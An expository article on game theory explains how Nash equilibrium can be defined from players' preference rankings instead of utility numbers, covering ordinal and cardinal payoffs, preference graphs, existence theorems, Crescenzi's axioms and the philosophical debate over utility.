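# Nash equilibrium defined from preferences instead of utility functions

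## Games, preferences and utility numbers

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each participant, such that no participant would do better by choosing differently while the others keep to their choices. The mathematician John Nash defined it in 1950, and it has become the most widely used solution in game theory, the study of decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Textbooks usually express "would do better" with numbers. Each participant assigns a utility, or payoff, to every outcome, and in an equilibrium nobody can raise their own utility by acting alone. Many economists, though, regard these numbers as shorthand for something more basic, each participant's ranking of the outcomes from better to worse. If they are right, it should be possible to define equilibrium directly from the rankings.

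### Strategic games

A strategic game consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's preferences over action profiles. An action profile is a list of actions, one for each player. If Ann and Bob can each go left or right, there are four profiles. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, distinguish a game from an ordinary decision problem by the players' preferences over whole profiles, because Ann may care about Bob's action as well as her own.

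The model leaves out time. Each player commits to an action without knowing what the others have chosen, which is all game theorists mean by calling the choices simultaneous. An action can be a single word or a long plan covering many contingencies, so the model also fits situations that unfold over time, as long as each player settles on a plan at the outset (Osborne 2005, *Strategic and extensive games*). The players can be people, firms or governments. Osborne and Rubinstein also allow flowers and animals, for which "preference" stands for the chances of reproductive success.

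### Preferences as rankings

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, she answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. She cannot report how strongly she prefers one to the other. Her preference relation is the record of these answers. She weakly prefers x to y if she finds x at least as good as y. She strictly prefers x to y if she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences need not be selfish, since she may rank an outcome highly because it is good for somebody else.

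Preferences are complete if they compare every pair of alternatives, allowing indifference. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. A sensible-looking rule can break either condition. If a parent ranks one holiday above another only when all her children do, she has no ranking of two holidays her children disagree about, so her preferences are incomplete. Someone who judges options by a majority of three criteria can have complete preferences that are not transitive. If the criteria rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

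Real people also express intransitive preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers online to make 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on six of the 84 possible triples of packages. Some of the inconsistency came from wording alone, since two of the packages were the same Paris weekend with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire's designers described it as long and exhausting, so the 15% is a poor guide to how people rank a handful of outcomes they care about. Still, the results show that transitivity is a substantive assumption. Most of game theory assumes both transitivity and completeness, and Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the term "preference relation" for rankings that satisfy both.

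### Numbers for a ranking

Writing out a ranking pair by pair is clumsy. Economists therefore represent it with a payoff function, also known as a utility function, which gives each alternative a number in such a way that

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person weakly prefers x to y.

In a game the alternatives are action profiles, and each player has a payoff function of their own.

If the alternatives are finite in number and the preferences are complete and transitive, such a function always exists. The proof in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* is a recipe. Find the worst alternatives, meaning those to which every other alternative is at least as good, and give them the number 1. Set them aside, give the worst of the remainder the number 2, and carry on until nothing is left. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is something worst at every stage. With the circular preferences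 above, the recipe fails at once, because each of the three options beats another. (With infinitely many alternatives, even some complete and transitive rankings have no payoff function.)

The recipe produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, but any numbers in the same order would do. Suppose a person likes A best, then B, then C. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. If the numbers represent only a ranking, the two sets carry the same information, and the second does not show that she likes A far more than B or barely distinguishes B from C. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, gives the same warning with the payoffs 0, 1, 100 and 0, 100, 101, and suggests that "preference indicator function" would be a better name than "payoff function". Numbers of this kind are called ordinal utilities, and any strictly increasing relabelling of them represents the same ranking.

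### Lotteries and mixed strategies

The difference between 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 begins to matter when chance comes in. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance A with probability ½ and C with probability ½. Would the person rather have this lottery, or B for certain? As Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, explains, her ranking of A, B and C gives no clue, because either answer is consistent with it. To study her choices under risk one has to add her preferences over lotteries to the model. Game theorists normally assume that she ranks lotteries by expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field, worked out in the 1940s which preferences over lotteries fit this assumption.)

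On that assumption, the two sets of numbers describe different preferences. With payoffs 3, 2, 1, the lottery has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as B, so she is indifferent. With 100, 2, 1, its expected payoff is 50.5 against 2 for B, so she takes the lottery. She would choose any lottery between A and C over B if the chance of A exceeded 1 in 99. The gaps between the numbers now show which risks she would accept.

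Cardinal utilities are numbers whose differences carry information. Their unit and zero are arbitrary, so the payoffs 3, 2, 1 represent the same preferences as 10, 5, 0, which we get by multiplying by five and subtracting five. The distinction between ordinal and cardinal payoffs is important enough that the textbook *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2024) covers them in separate parts and introduces randomised play only with cardinal payoffs.

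Randomised play is where lotteries enter a game. A pure strategy is the choice of one action for certain, and a mixed strategy is a choice among actions with stated probabilities. The players randomise independently, so the probability of an action profile is the product of the individual probabilities. If Ann goes left with probability ⅓ and Bob with probability ¼, both go left with probability 1/12. A list α of mixed strategies, one for each player, therefore amounts to a lottery over action profiles. Player i's expected payoff from it is

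Uᵢ(α) = the sum, over all action profiles a, of (probability of a under α) × uᵢ(a).

Osborne also reads the probabilities as shares of a population in which each individual always takes the same action, but different individuals take different actions. A player meets an opponent drawn at random, so no individual has to randomize.

### Nash's definition

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, set out the idea in a note of little more than a page. One list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in it gives its player the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies in the other list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. A year later Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, put the condition in the form that textbooks still follow. In present-day notation, a list of mixed strategies α* is an equilibrium if, for every player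 i,

Uᵢ(α*) ≥ Uᵢ(αᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) for every mixed strategy αᵢ of player i,

where (αᵢ, α*₋ᵢ) is the list in which player i switches to αᵢ and everyone else stays with α*.

To check whether α* is an equilibrium, it is enough to compare single actions. A player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from the actions in it, so no mixture does better than the best single action. α* is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability does at least as well, against the others' strategies, as any other action available to that player. This means that a player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent among the actions she mixes.

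Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, though it may involve mixed strategies. In the 1950 note he relied on two facts. If two strategies are both best against what the others do, so is any mixture of them; and because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, best strategies cannot suddenly stop being best in the limit. With these in hand, a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani yields a list that counters itself. The 1951 proof is more hands-on. Start from any list of mixed strategies and compute, for each of a player's actions, how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero. Then adjust the probabilities:

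new probability of an action = (old probability + gain from that action) ÷ (1 + sum of the player's gains).

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves some list of strategies unchanged, and Nash showed that the unchanged lists are exactly the equilibria. The probabilities move exactly when some player has a gain above zero, and the sizes of the gains determine how far.

Nash said very little about the payoffs themselves. He called them "payments" in the 1950 note, and in the 1951 paper he defined a payoff function as a rule that assigns a real number to each list of pure strategies. He added that payoffs "should be in utility units" only near the end of that paper, in a bracketed remark in a passage on cooperative games. Nash also thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that one player's payoffs are comparable with another's. His definition of equilibrium involves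 no such comparison, because each inequality contains only one player's payoffs.

### Two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known strategic game. *A Course in Game Theory* traces it to unpublished papers by Howard Raiffa in 1951 and Merrill Flood in 1952, and credits Albert Tucker with the usual story. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay quiet or "fink" (confess and implicate the other). If only one finks, that suspect goes free and the other is convicted of the major crime. If both fink, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay quiet, they can be convicted only of a minor crime. Each suspect ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as finking alone, both staying quiet, both finking, and being the only one to stay quiet. Osborne represents this ranking with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

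| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: Quiet | Player 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Fink** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fink yields one unit more than Quiet whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Neither player therefore plays Quiet with positive probability in equilibrium, so (Fink, Fink) is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer (Quiet, Quiet).

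Osborne compares this table with another in which the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The players rank the outcomes the same way in both. With the original payoffs, player 1 is indifferent between (Quiet, Quiet) for certain and an even chance of (Fink, Quiet) or (Fink, Fink), since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. With the altered payoffs, she strictly prefers (Quiet, Quiet), which gives her 3 against an expected 2.5. The players' attitudes to risk differ between the two tables, but (Fink, Fink) is the only equilibrium in both.

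In the coordination game, two players each choose B or C and want above all to match.

| Coordination game | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (B, B) and (C, C) are equilibria, and both players are better off at (C, C). In a third equilibrium, each player chooses B with probability ⅔ and C with probability ⅓. Against such an opponent, B and C give the same expected payoff (⅔ × 1 = ⅓ × 2), so a player has no reason to favour either.

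If the 2s at (C, C) are replaced with 100s, each player still ranks (C, C) first, (B, B) second and the two mismatches last. (B, B) and (C, C) are still equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium changes because each player must now choose B with probability 100/101 to keep the other indifferent. If the payoffs are cardinal, this is unsurprising, since the new numbers describe players with a different attitude to risk. But if the payoffs are ordinal, the new numbers describe the same players, and the mixed equilibrium has changed although nothing about them has. This raises the question of which parts of Nash's payoff definition concern the players and which concern only the numbers chosen to describe them.

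## Nash equilibrium written with preference relations

As long as the players use pure strategies, the payoff numbers can go altogether. Write a ≿ᵢ b for "player i weakly prefers profile a to profile b". Osborne and Rubinstein define a Nash equilibrium as an action profile a* such that, for every player i,

a* ≿ᵢ (aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every action aᵢ of player i,

where (aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) is, as before, a* with only player i's choice changed. If payoff functions represent the players' preferences, this is the same condition as uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ), so the two definitions pick out the same profiles. Relabelling the payoffs cannot create or destroy a pure equilibrium, because the definition contains no payoffs to relabel.

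An equivalent definition uses best replies. An action is a best reply to the others' actions if the player strictly prefers no other action against them, and a* is an equilibrium exactly when every player's action is a best reply to the rest. To find an equilibrium, one can work out each player's best replies to every combination of the others' actions, then look for a profile in which every action is a best reply to the rest, though this is not always quick.

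In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (Quiet, Quiet) is not an equilibrium, because each suspect would rather be the only one to fink. Neither (Quiet, Fink) nor (Fink, Quiet) is an equilibrium, because the quiet suspect gets their worst outcome and would rather that both finked. (Fink, Fink) is an equilibrium, because a suspect who switched to Quiet would be the only quiet one, so neither wants to switch. It is the only equilibrium, and we can find it from the suspects' preferences without using the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0.

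The definition does need the players' actual preferences, which a table of prizes doesn't supply. Bonanno takes an example from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Sarah and Steven each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, the stealer gets $100,000 and the other nothing, and if both steal, both get nothing. If each cares only about their own winnings, every profile except (Split, Split) is an equilibrium, since a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way and has no reason to switch. But suppose each likes the even split best, then winning everything, then the other winning everything, and likes it least when nobody wins. Then (Split, Split) is the only equilibrium, even though the rules and prizes are the same.

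### Which comparisons count

The definition uses only a small part of each ranking. A player compares a* with the profiles that she could reach by changing her own action. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it never matters how she ranks two profiles in which the others act differently. (A game that specifies only the comparisons that do matter is a context-ordinal game.)

Nash equilibrium uses only part of a player's preferences over action profiles. A two-player game with three actions each has nine profiles, which a player can rank in 9! = 362,880 ways, leaving ties aside. For each of the opponent's actions, her ranking of the profiles gives a ranking of her own three actions. There are only 6³ = 216 combinations of these three rankings, and each is compatible with 1,680 different rankings of the nine profiles. Equilibrium depends only on the top action in each of the three rankings,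 which leaves 3³ = 27 patterns of best replies.

In a two-by-two game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can rank the four profiles in 24 ways. In six of these, Fink is better than Quiet whatever the other player does. Pairing each of player 1's six rankings with each of player 2's gives 36 games, and (Fink, Fink) is the only equilibrium of each. Both players prefer (Quiet, Quiet) to (Fink, Fink) in only one of the 36, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

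We can do the same thing with payoffs by subtracting 3 from each player's payoff in the usual table whenever the other player chooses Quiet.

| Altered game | Player 2: Quiet | Player 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Quiet** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Fink** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Fink still yields one unit more than Quiet, whatever the other player does (0 instead of −1, or 1 instead of 0), so (Fink, Fink) is still the only equilibrium. But it is now the best outcome for both players, and (Quiet, Quiet) is the worst. The original game was a dilemma because both players preferred (Quiet, Quiet) to (Fink, Fink). Those two profiles differ in both players' actions, so neither player's equilibrium condition compares them.

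*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) describes a general version of this trick. For any profile in any game, two players can each be given a large bonus that they receive whenever everyone except that player acts as in the profile. Players cannot affect their own bonuses, so their preferences between their own actions do not change, and all the equilibria, including the mixed ones, stay the same. But both players receive their bonuses only in the chosen profile, which has the highest total payoff in the game if the bonus is large enough. We therefore cannot infer from a profile being an equilibrium whether all the players would be better off at another profile.

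The comparisons that the definition leaves out can still matter for theorems about equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein call a two-player game strictly competitive if the players rank the profiles in exactly opposite ways. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria of such a game. Player 1 weakly prefers (x, y) to (x′, y), because x is a best reply to y. Player 2 weakly prefers (x′, y′) to (x′, y), so player 1, whose ranking is the reverse, weakly prefers (x′, y) to (x′, y′). By the same two steps starting from (x′, y′), player 1 weakly prefers (x′, y′) to (x, y′) and (x, y′) to (x, y). By transitivity, player 1 is indifferent among all four profiles, and so is player 2. Therefore (x, y′) and (x′, y) are also equilibria, and the players need not coordinate on which equilibrium to play. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this with payoffs, but the argument also works with rankings, provided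 that each player's ranking compares profiles in which the opponent's action differs.

### Preference graphs

The comparisons that matter for equilibrium can be drawn as a graph, which Biggar and Shames call the preference graph. Each profile is a node. An arrow joins any two profiles that differ in only one player's action, and it points to the profile that player prefers. If the player is indifferent, there are arrows both ways. A three-by-three game has 18 such pairs, whereas complete rankings for both players would involve 72 comparisons. Without ties, a pure equilibrium is a node that no arrow leaves.

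Two-by-two games without ties have only four different graphs, apart from changes in the names of players and actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every path leads to (Fink, Fink). The coordination game has two nodes that no arrow leaves, (B, B) and (C, C). In a third kind of game, only one player has an action that is better whatever the other does. The fourth kind is Matching Pennies, in which two people each show Head or Tail. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. From (Head, Head), the second person wants to switch to Tail, then the first to Tail, then the second to Head, then the first to Head. The arrows form a cycle through all four outcomes, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

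A two-by-two graph can have 16 patterns of arrows, and only two of them are circles, which have no pure equilibrium. With three actions each, the two players have 27 × 27 = 729 combinations of best replies, and 156 of them, about 21%, contain no pure equilibrium. The share rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of actions grows.

Biggar and Shames suggest looking in such cases for a set of profiles instead of a single one. A "sink equilibrium" is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and within which one can follow arrows from any profile to any other. Every finite game has at least one, and players who keep switching, one at a time, to actions they prefer always end up inside one. In Matching Pennies the sink equilibrium contains all four profiles, so it rules nothing out. It is more informative in a three-action game that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Both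 players get their worst outcome when they choose the same action, and at each of the other six profiles exactly one of them wants to switch. These six profiles form a cycle, which is the only sink equilibrium. With Shapley's usual payoffs, the only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing all three actions with equal probability, so a third of the time they end up at a profile that both want to leave. The sink equilibrium excludes those profiles. However, it can include actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, which no Nash equilibrium does.

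### Conditions for a pure equilibrium

Several theorems guarantee a pure equilibrium from properties of the rankings alone. One applies to games in which actions vary continuously, like prices or quantities. The economist Gérard Debreu published an early result of this kind in 1952, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove a simple version. Each player's actions must form a closed, bounded and convex set, such as an interval. Preferences must be continuous, so that if a player weakly prefers each profile in one converging sequence to its counterpart in another, she also weakly prefers the first limit to the second. Preferences must also have convex upper sets, which means that, with the others' actions fixed, if she finds two actions at least as good as a third, she finds every action between those two at least as good as the third.

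For an example, suppose that two players each name a number between 0 and 20, and each wants to be as close as possible to the midpoint between 10 and the other's number. If the other names 14, the target is 12, and everything from 11 to 13 is at least as good as 11. That is an interval, as the condition requires. In equilibrium both name 10. (Osborne has a game with these preferences but writes them as a payoff function, aᵢ(c + aⱼ − aᵢ), which for c = 10 gives the same ranking of a player's own numbers.)

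The proof uses Kakutani's theorem just as Nash's note of 1950 did, but with continuity and convex upper sets doing the work that averages of payoffs did there. Convex upper sets, for instance, ensure that any action between two best replies is also a best reply. Nash's own theorem is the special case in which the "actions" are mixed strategies and the players rank them by expected payoff. (Economists have also proved existence for some players whose preferences are incomplete or cyclic.)

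Without the convexity condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each choose a point between 0 and 1. The first wants to be as close as possible to the second, who wants to be as far away as possible. These preferences are continuous, but there is no equilibrium, because the first player wants to move whenever the points differ and the second wants to move whenever they coincide. If the first chooses ½, the second likes 0 and 1 equally and everything in between less, so the set of points the second likes at least as much as 0 contains only 0 and 1, and is not convex.

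In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced another kind of condition that does apply to finite games. A game has an ordinal potential if there is a single function P on the profiles such that, whenever one player alone switches action, P rises exactly when that player strictly prefers the new profile. If players switch one at a time, each to an action they prefer, P rises at every step. A finite game has only finitely many profiles, so this process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. Biggar and Shames note that a game without ties has an ordinal potential exactly when the arrows in its preference graph never form a cycle. Matching Pennies has no ordinal potential because its arrows form a cycle of four steps, and P would have to rise at each step yet return to its starting value.

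The congestion games of the economist Robert Rosenthal are potential games. An example is drivers choosing among roads when the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers take it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of players who fink is a potential. It is highest at (Fink, Fink), so a potential does not measure how well the players are doing. The same potential works for the altered game, in which (Fink, Fink) is best for everybody.

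A third approach needs actions that run from low to high, such as prices or levels of effort. Roughly, high actions by the others must make a player keener on high actions herself, which economists call strategic complementarity. The first theories of such games required a player's gain in payoff from moving up to grow as the others moved up. Yu (2024) explains in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* that this requirement depends on being able to add and subtract payoffs, and that relabelling the payoffs may destroy it. Suppose a player gets 0 from a low action and 1 from a high one when the other plays low, and 10 and 12 when the other plays high. Her gain from the high action grows from 1 to 2. Relabelling the four payoffs as 0, 2, 3 and 4 keeps their order, but the gain then shrinks from 2 to 1.

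Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced the differences with two conditions on order. Under the single crossing property, a player who weakly prefers a higher action to a lower one when the others' actions are low still does when their actions are higher, and likewise for strict preference. Quasisupermodularity matters only when an action has several parts, as when a firm chooses both a price and an advertising budget. If raising the price is worthwhile with a small budget, it must also be worthwhile with a large one, again in both the weak and the strict sense. The two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a player's best choices to move up as the others' actions, or the range of actions open to her, move up.

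In a finite game, we can show that an equilibrium exists by starting everyone at their lowest action and letting each player switch to their lowest best reply. Nobody can move below their lowest action, so the actions rise or stay the same. Because the others' actions have not fallen, each player's next lowest best reply is at least as high as the last, and the process continues until nobody moves. The final actions form an equilibrium, and no equilibrium lies below it. Starting from the highest actions and using the highest best replies leads to the highest equilibrium. In the coordination game, with B as the low action and C as the high one, the two procedures stop immediately, at (B, B) and (C, C).

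Yu proves a theorem about the existence and structure of these equilibria that relies only on order, without the continuity assumptions usual for infinite games. Its "payoffs" can be elements of any totally ordered set, not just numbers. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima 2019, last revised March 2026) relaxes the conditions on the actions instead. The standard theory requires any two actions to have a single lowest action above both of them. Che and colleagues allow several, none of which lies below another, and still find a pure equilibrium under suitably adapted ordinal conditions. Their theorem covers price competition in which the cheapest firm takes the whole market. A firm's profit jumps when it undercuts a rival by a penny, so theorems like Debreu's, which rely on continuity, do not apply.

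Complementarity implies a potential in two-player games without ties if one player has at most three actions or both have at most four, but not in general. Biggar and Shames reproduce a four-by-five game, due to the mathematician Ulrich Berger, that has complementarities but whose arrows contain a cycle. Starting from the lowest actions still leads to an equilibrium in that game, but players who switch to any action they prefer might cycle forever.

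### Crescenzi's four axioms

One can also arrive at the definition by asking what a reasonable way of solving games should look like. Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, imagines an impartial selector who looks at each game and picks some of its profiles, possibly none, as solutions. The players' preferences over profiles are complete and transitive, but they need not have a utility representation of any kind. Crescenzi puts four requirements on the selector:

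- Joint dominance. If every player has an action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the others do, then the profile of those actions is a solution.
- Invariance to strictly dominated strategies. Deleting actions that are strictly worse than some remaining action, whatever the others do, leaves the set of solutions unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant strategies. If a profile is a solution, it remains one in any smaller game that still contains it.
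- Merging consistency. If a profile is a solution of two games that agree on the players' preferences, it is also a solution of the game in which each player can use their actions from either.

The last two are versions of familiar principles about individual choice. If a diner picks fish from a long menu, she should also pick it from a shorter menu that includes it, and if she picks it from each of two menus, she should pick it when the restaurant combines them. (Yves Sprumont used almost the same two conditions in 2000 to characterise choices that could have come from equilibrium play.)

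Crescenzi proves that only one rule meets all four requirements: select every Nash equilibrium and nothing else. For the proof, suppose first that the selector accepts a profile s even though one player, Ann, would strictly prefer to switch to another action t. Shrink the game until Ann can choose only between t and her action in s, and everyone else can choose only their action in s. By independence, s is still a solution. But t now strictly dominates Ann's original action, so deleting that action should leave the solutions unchanged. This is impossible, because deleting it also removes s. Hence the selector accepts only equilibria.

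For the other half, let s be any equilibrium, and suppose only Ann has a choice while everyone else must play their part of s. Her action in s is at least as good as any other, so s is a solution of this game by joint dominance. The same is true of the game in which only Bob has a choice. Merging the two games gives one in which both Ann and Bob choose, and s is a solution of that game by merging consistency. Adding the remaining players one at a time in the same way restores the full game, so the selector must include every equilibrium.

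None of the four requirements is redundant. For example, a selector that never picks anything satisfies all of them except joint dominance, and one that accepts every profile violates only the rule about dominated strategies. Merging consistency is probably the most debatable requirement. When Ann's small game is merged with Bob's, the result contains profiles that were in neither small game, in which both players have departed from s. Under the axiom, these profiles cannot count against s. Crescenzi gives an example in which this matters.

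| Crescenzi's example | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

(D, R) is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 would lose by switching to U and player 2 would gain nothing by switching to L. But both players would be better off if they moved together to (U, L). Some game theorists therefore prefer strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959 and which requires that no group of players can gain by a joint switch. Under that rule, (D, R) is a solution of each small game but not of the full one, so the rule violates merging consistency. Someone who thinks the players ought to leave (D, R) together has a reason to reject merging consistency, and the theorem is not an argument for keeping it. The theorem does show that anyone who accepts all four requirements is committed to Nash equilibrium, whether or not utilities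 exist.

The theorem depends on which games the selector must cover, because the proof moves from a game to much smaller ones. If the selector applies only to games in which players may mix their actions in any proportions, these smaller games are missing, since a choice between exactly two strategies excludes all mixtures of them. Crescenzi can include mixed strategies only by treating them like any other strategies and admitting games that offer a player just one or two of them. Players must then have preferences over profiles of mixed strategies, which their rankings of pure action profiles do not determine.

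## The case for starting from preferences, and the objections

The fact that we can define equilibrium without utilities doesn't mean we should. Most nineteenth-century economists would have thought the preference definition backwards. They held that people choose whatever gives them the most pleasure, and they called the amount of pleasure "utility". On this view, Ann prefers tea to coffee because tea gives her more utility.

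### From pleasure to rankings

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the shift to preferences began with Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so Pareto argued that social scientists should consider only which of two things a person likes better, not by how much.

In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that the theory of consumer demand works on those terms. A shopper's purchases depend on the rate at which she would trade one good for another, and this rate is the same for every payoff function that represents her ranking. Suppose she has 2 apples and 6 loaves, and the number of apples times the number of loaves represents her preferences. This product rises at a rate of 6 per extra apple and 2 per extra loaf, so at the margin an apple is worth three loaves to her. If we square the product, the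 rates become 144 and 48, and an apple is still worth three loaves. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, describes the result as a revolution that purged demand theory of measurable utility.

Hicks and Allen still thought of preferences as states of mind. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preferences by choices alone, but most economists did not follow him that far.

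Cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the gaps between numbers have meaning, returned in 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from preferences between lotteries. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had done something similar in 1926.) Leonard Savage went further in 1954, deriving a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences between acts whose consequences depend on facts she is unsure of. The old quantities of pleasure were cardinal too, but now the theorist starts from preferences and constructs the numbers to fit them. Gérard Debreu, following earlier work by Herman Wold, studied which rankings have a payoff function, and found in 1954 that some complete and transitive rankings have none.

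By then preferences had become the usual starting point in the theory of individual choice. Economists and philosophers have given four main arguments for starting from them, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Comparisons can be tested

Pareto's complaint about measurement survives as an argument about evidence:

- A theory of behaviour should start from claims about people that observation could show to be false.
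- "She prefers x to y" is such a claim, because we can offer her both and see which she takes.
- "She gets 7 units of utility from x" is not. Whatever she chooses, 70 units would fit just as well, as long as the other numbers stay in the right order.

It follows that the theory should start from comparisons. A single choice cannot refute the idea that someone has a ranking, since there is always some ranking with that choice at the top. A pattern of choices can. Osborne imagines a diner who orders the same dish whenever her favourite bistro has no specials. If she switches to another dish from the regular menu on a day when there is a special, no ranking fits her behaviour. (This assumes that if she were indifferent between the two dishes, she would sometimes have varied her order anyway.)

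Von Neumann and Morgenstern made utilities testable too, but the tests are themselves choices, so the evidence for cardinal utilities consists of more preference comparisons. To find out whether B lies closer to A or to C on Ann's utility scale, we ask whether she would rather have B or an even chance of A and C.

A more serious objection, from psychologists, is that there may be no settled preference for the test to find. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but named a higher selling price for the second. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects which preference they construct. Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday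 survey contains a milder case. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between the two descriptions of the same Paris weekend, yet a quarter of respondents gave intransitive answers because they ranked a third, slightly different weekend differently against each description.

These findings are evidence against the view that people have a complete ranking in their heads. They count just as much against starting from utilities, because a selling price is a number, and the prices were as unstable as the choices. Claims about preferences are still testable, since the experiments can be evidence against stable preferences only if such claims can turn out to be false.

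A defender of transitivity could still explain away every failed test by redescribing the options. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different things, Jack's cycle disappears, and the same move removes any other cycle. To keep the test meaningful, we need a rule for when two options are the same. The philosopher John Broome proposes that outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. The test then depends on a prior judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which is more than most economists want to assume.

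Some such rule seems unavoidable in game theory too. Anyone modelling the Prisoner's Dilemma must decide whether "going free" and "going free after betraying a friend" are one outcome or two, and the suspects' preferences can be tested only after that decision.

### Relabelling the payoffs

Payoff numbers can suggest comparisons that a player's ranking of outcomes doesn't support. If her best, second-best and worst outcomes have payoffs 100, 2 and 1, she seems to gain more by moving from second-best to best than from worst to second-best. The payoffs 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking, but they make the two gains equal, so the comparison depends on the choice of numbers rather than on her preferences. Similarly, 20°C looks twice as warm as 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

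The argument for starting from preferences has three premises. Different sets of numbers can represent a player equally well. A true statement about a player is true because of some fact about her. And if a statement is true with one valid set of numbers and false with another, no fact about her makes it true. The choice between valid sets doesn't affect whether statements about pure equilibria are true, but it does affect statements about the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game unless the payoffs are cardinal. If we write our definitions with preference relations, we can't make statements that depend on this choice.

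The first premise assumes, without argument, which sets of numbers are valid. If strength of feeling is a real feature of people, then numbers that misrepresent it are not valid, and 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe different players. People talk as if it were real. Osborne and Rubinstein list "I slightly prefer a to b" and "I love a and hate b" among the things we ordinarily say, and then leave strength out of their model by stipulation. The argument from relabelling therefore cannot show that strengths of preference do not exist, only what we may conclude from a ranking alone.

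Defining a pure equilibrium requires only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Two players with the same ranking have the same best replies, even if one loves her best outcome and the other barely distinguishes it from the next, so we can leave open whether strengths of preference exist. When players randomise, we must also describe their attitudes to risk, and the utility numbers that represent their preferences can then be changed only by choosing a new unit and zero. Even then, the gaps between the numbers need not measure strength of feeling, since someone may turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk, however much she would love to win.

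Hammond would have liked economists to speak of a class of equivalent utility functions, where two functions are equivalent if they represent the same ranking. He thinks this would have been more precise and perhaps less confusing. It would also let us avoid meaningless statements without giving up numbers. But we need the ranking to say which functions belong to the class, so the proposal amounts to the preference definition in another notation.

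### Whether utility explains preference

Suppose Jill takes a banana when she could have had an apple, and somebody explains that the banana has more utility for her. That may be right if utility means pleasure, but the explanation is circular if utility means what most economists now mean by it. They give the banana a higher number because Jill prefers it, so the number cannot explain her preference. Hausman, who uses this example, pictures Jill listing her options on lined paper with the better ones higher up. An option's utility only indicates which line it is on. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the mistake of explaining preferences by utility the "Causal Utility Fallacy", which is the title of a section in Binmore (2009), *Rational Decisions*.

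The mistake of thinking that utilities explain preferences is most tempting when there is arithmetic to do. In *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017), Hausman describes students first learning about expected utility. They average someone's utilities for $100 and for nothing, and seem to have explained why she values an even chance of $100 as she does.

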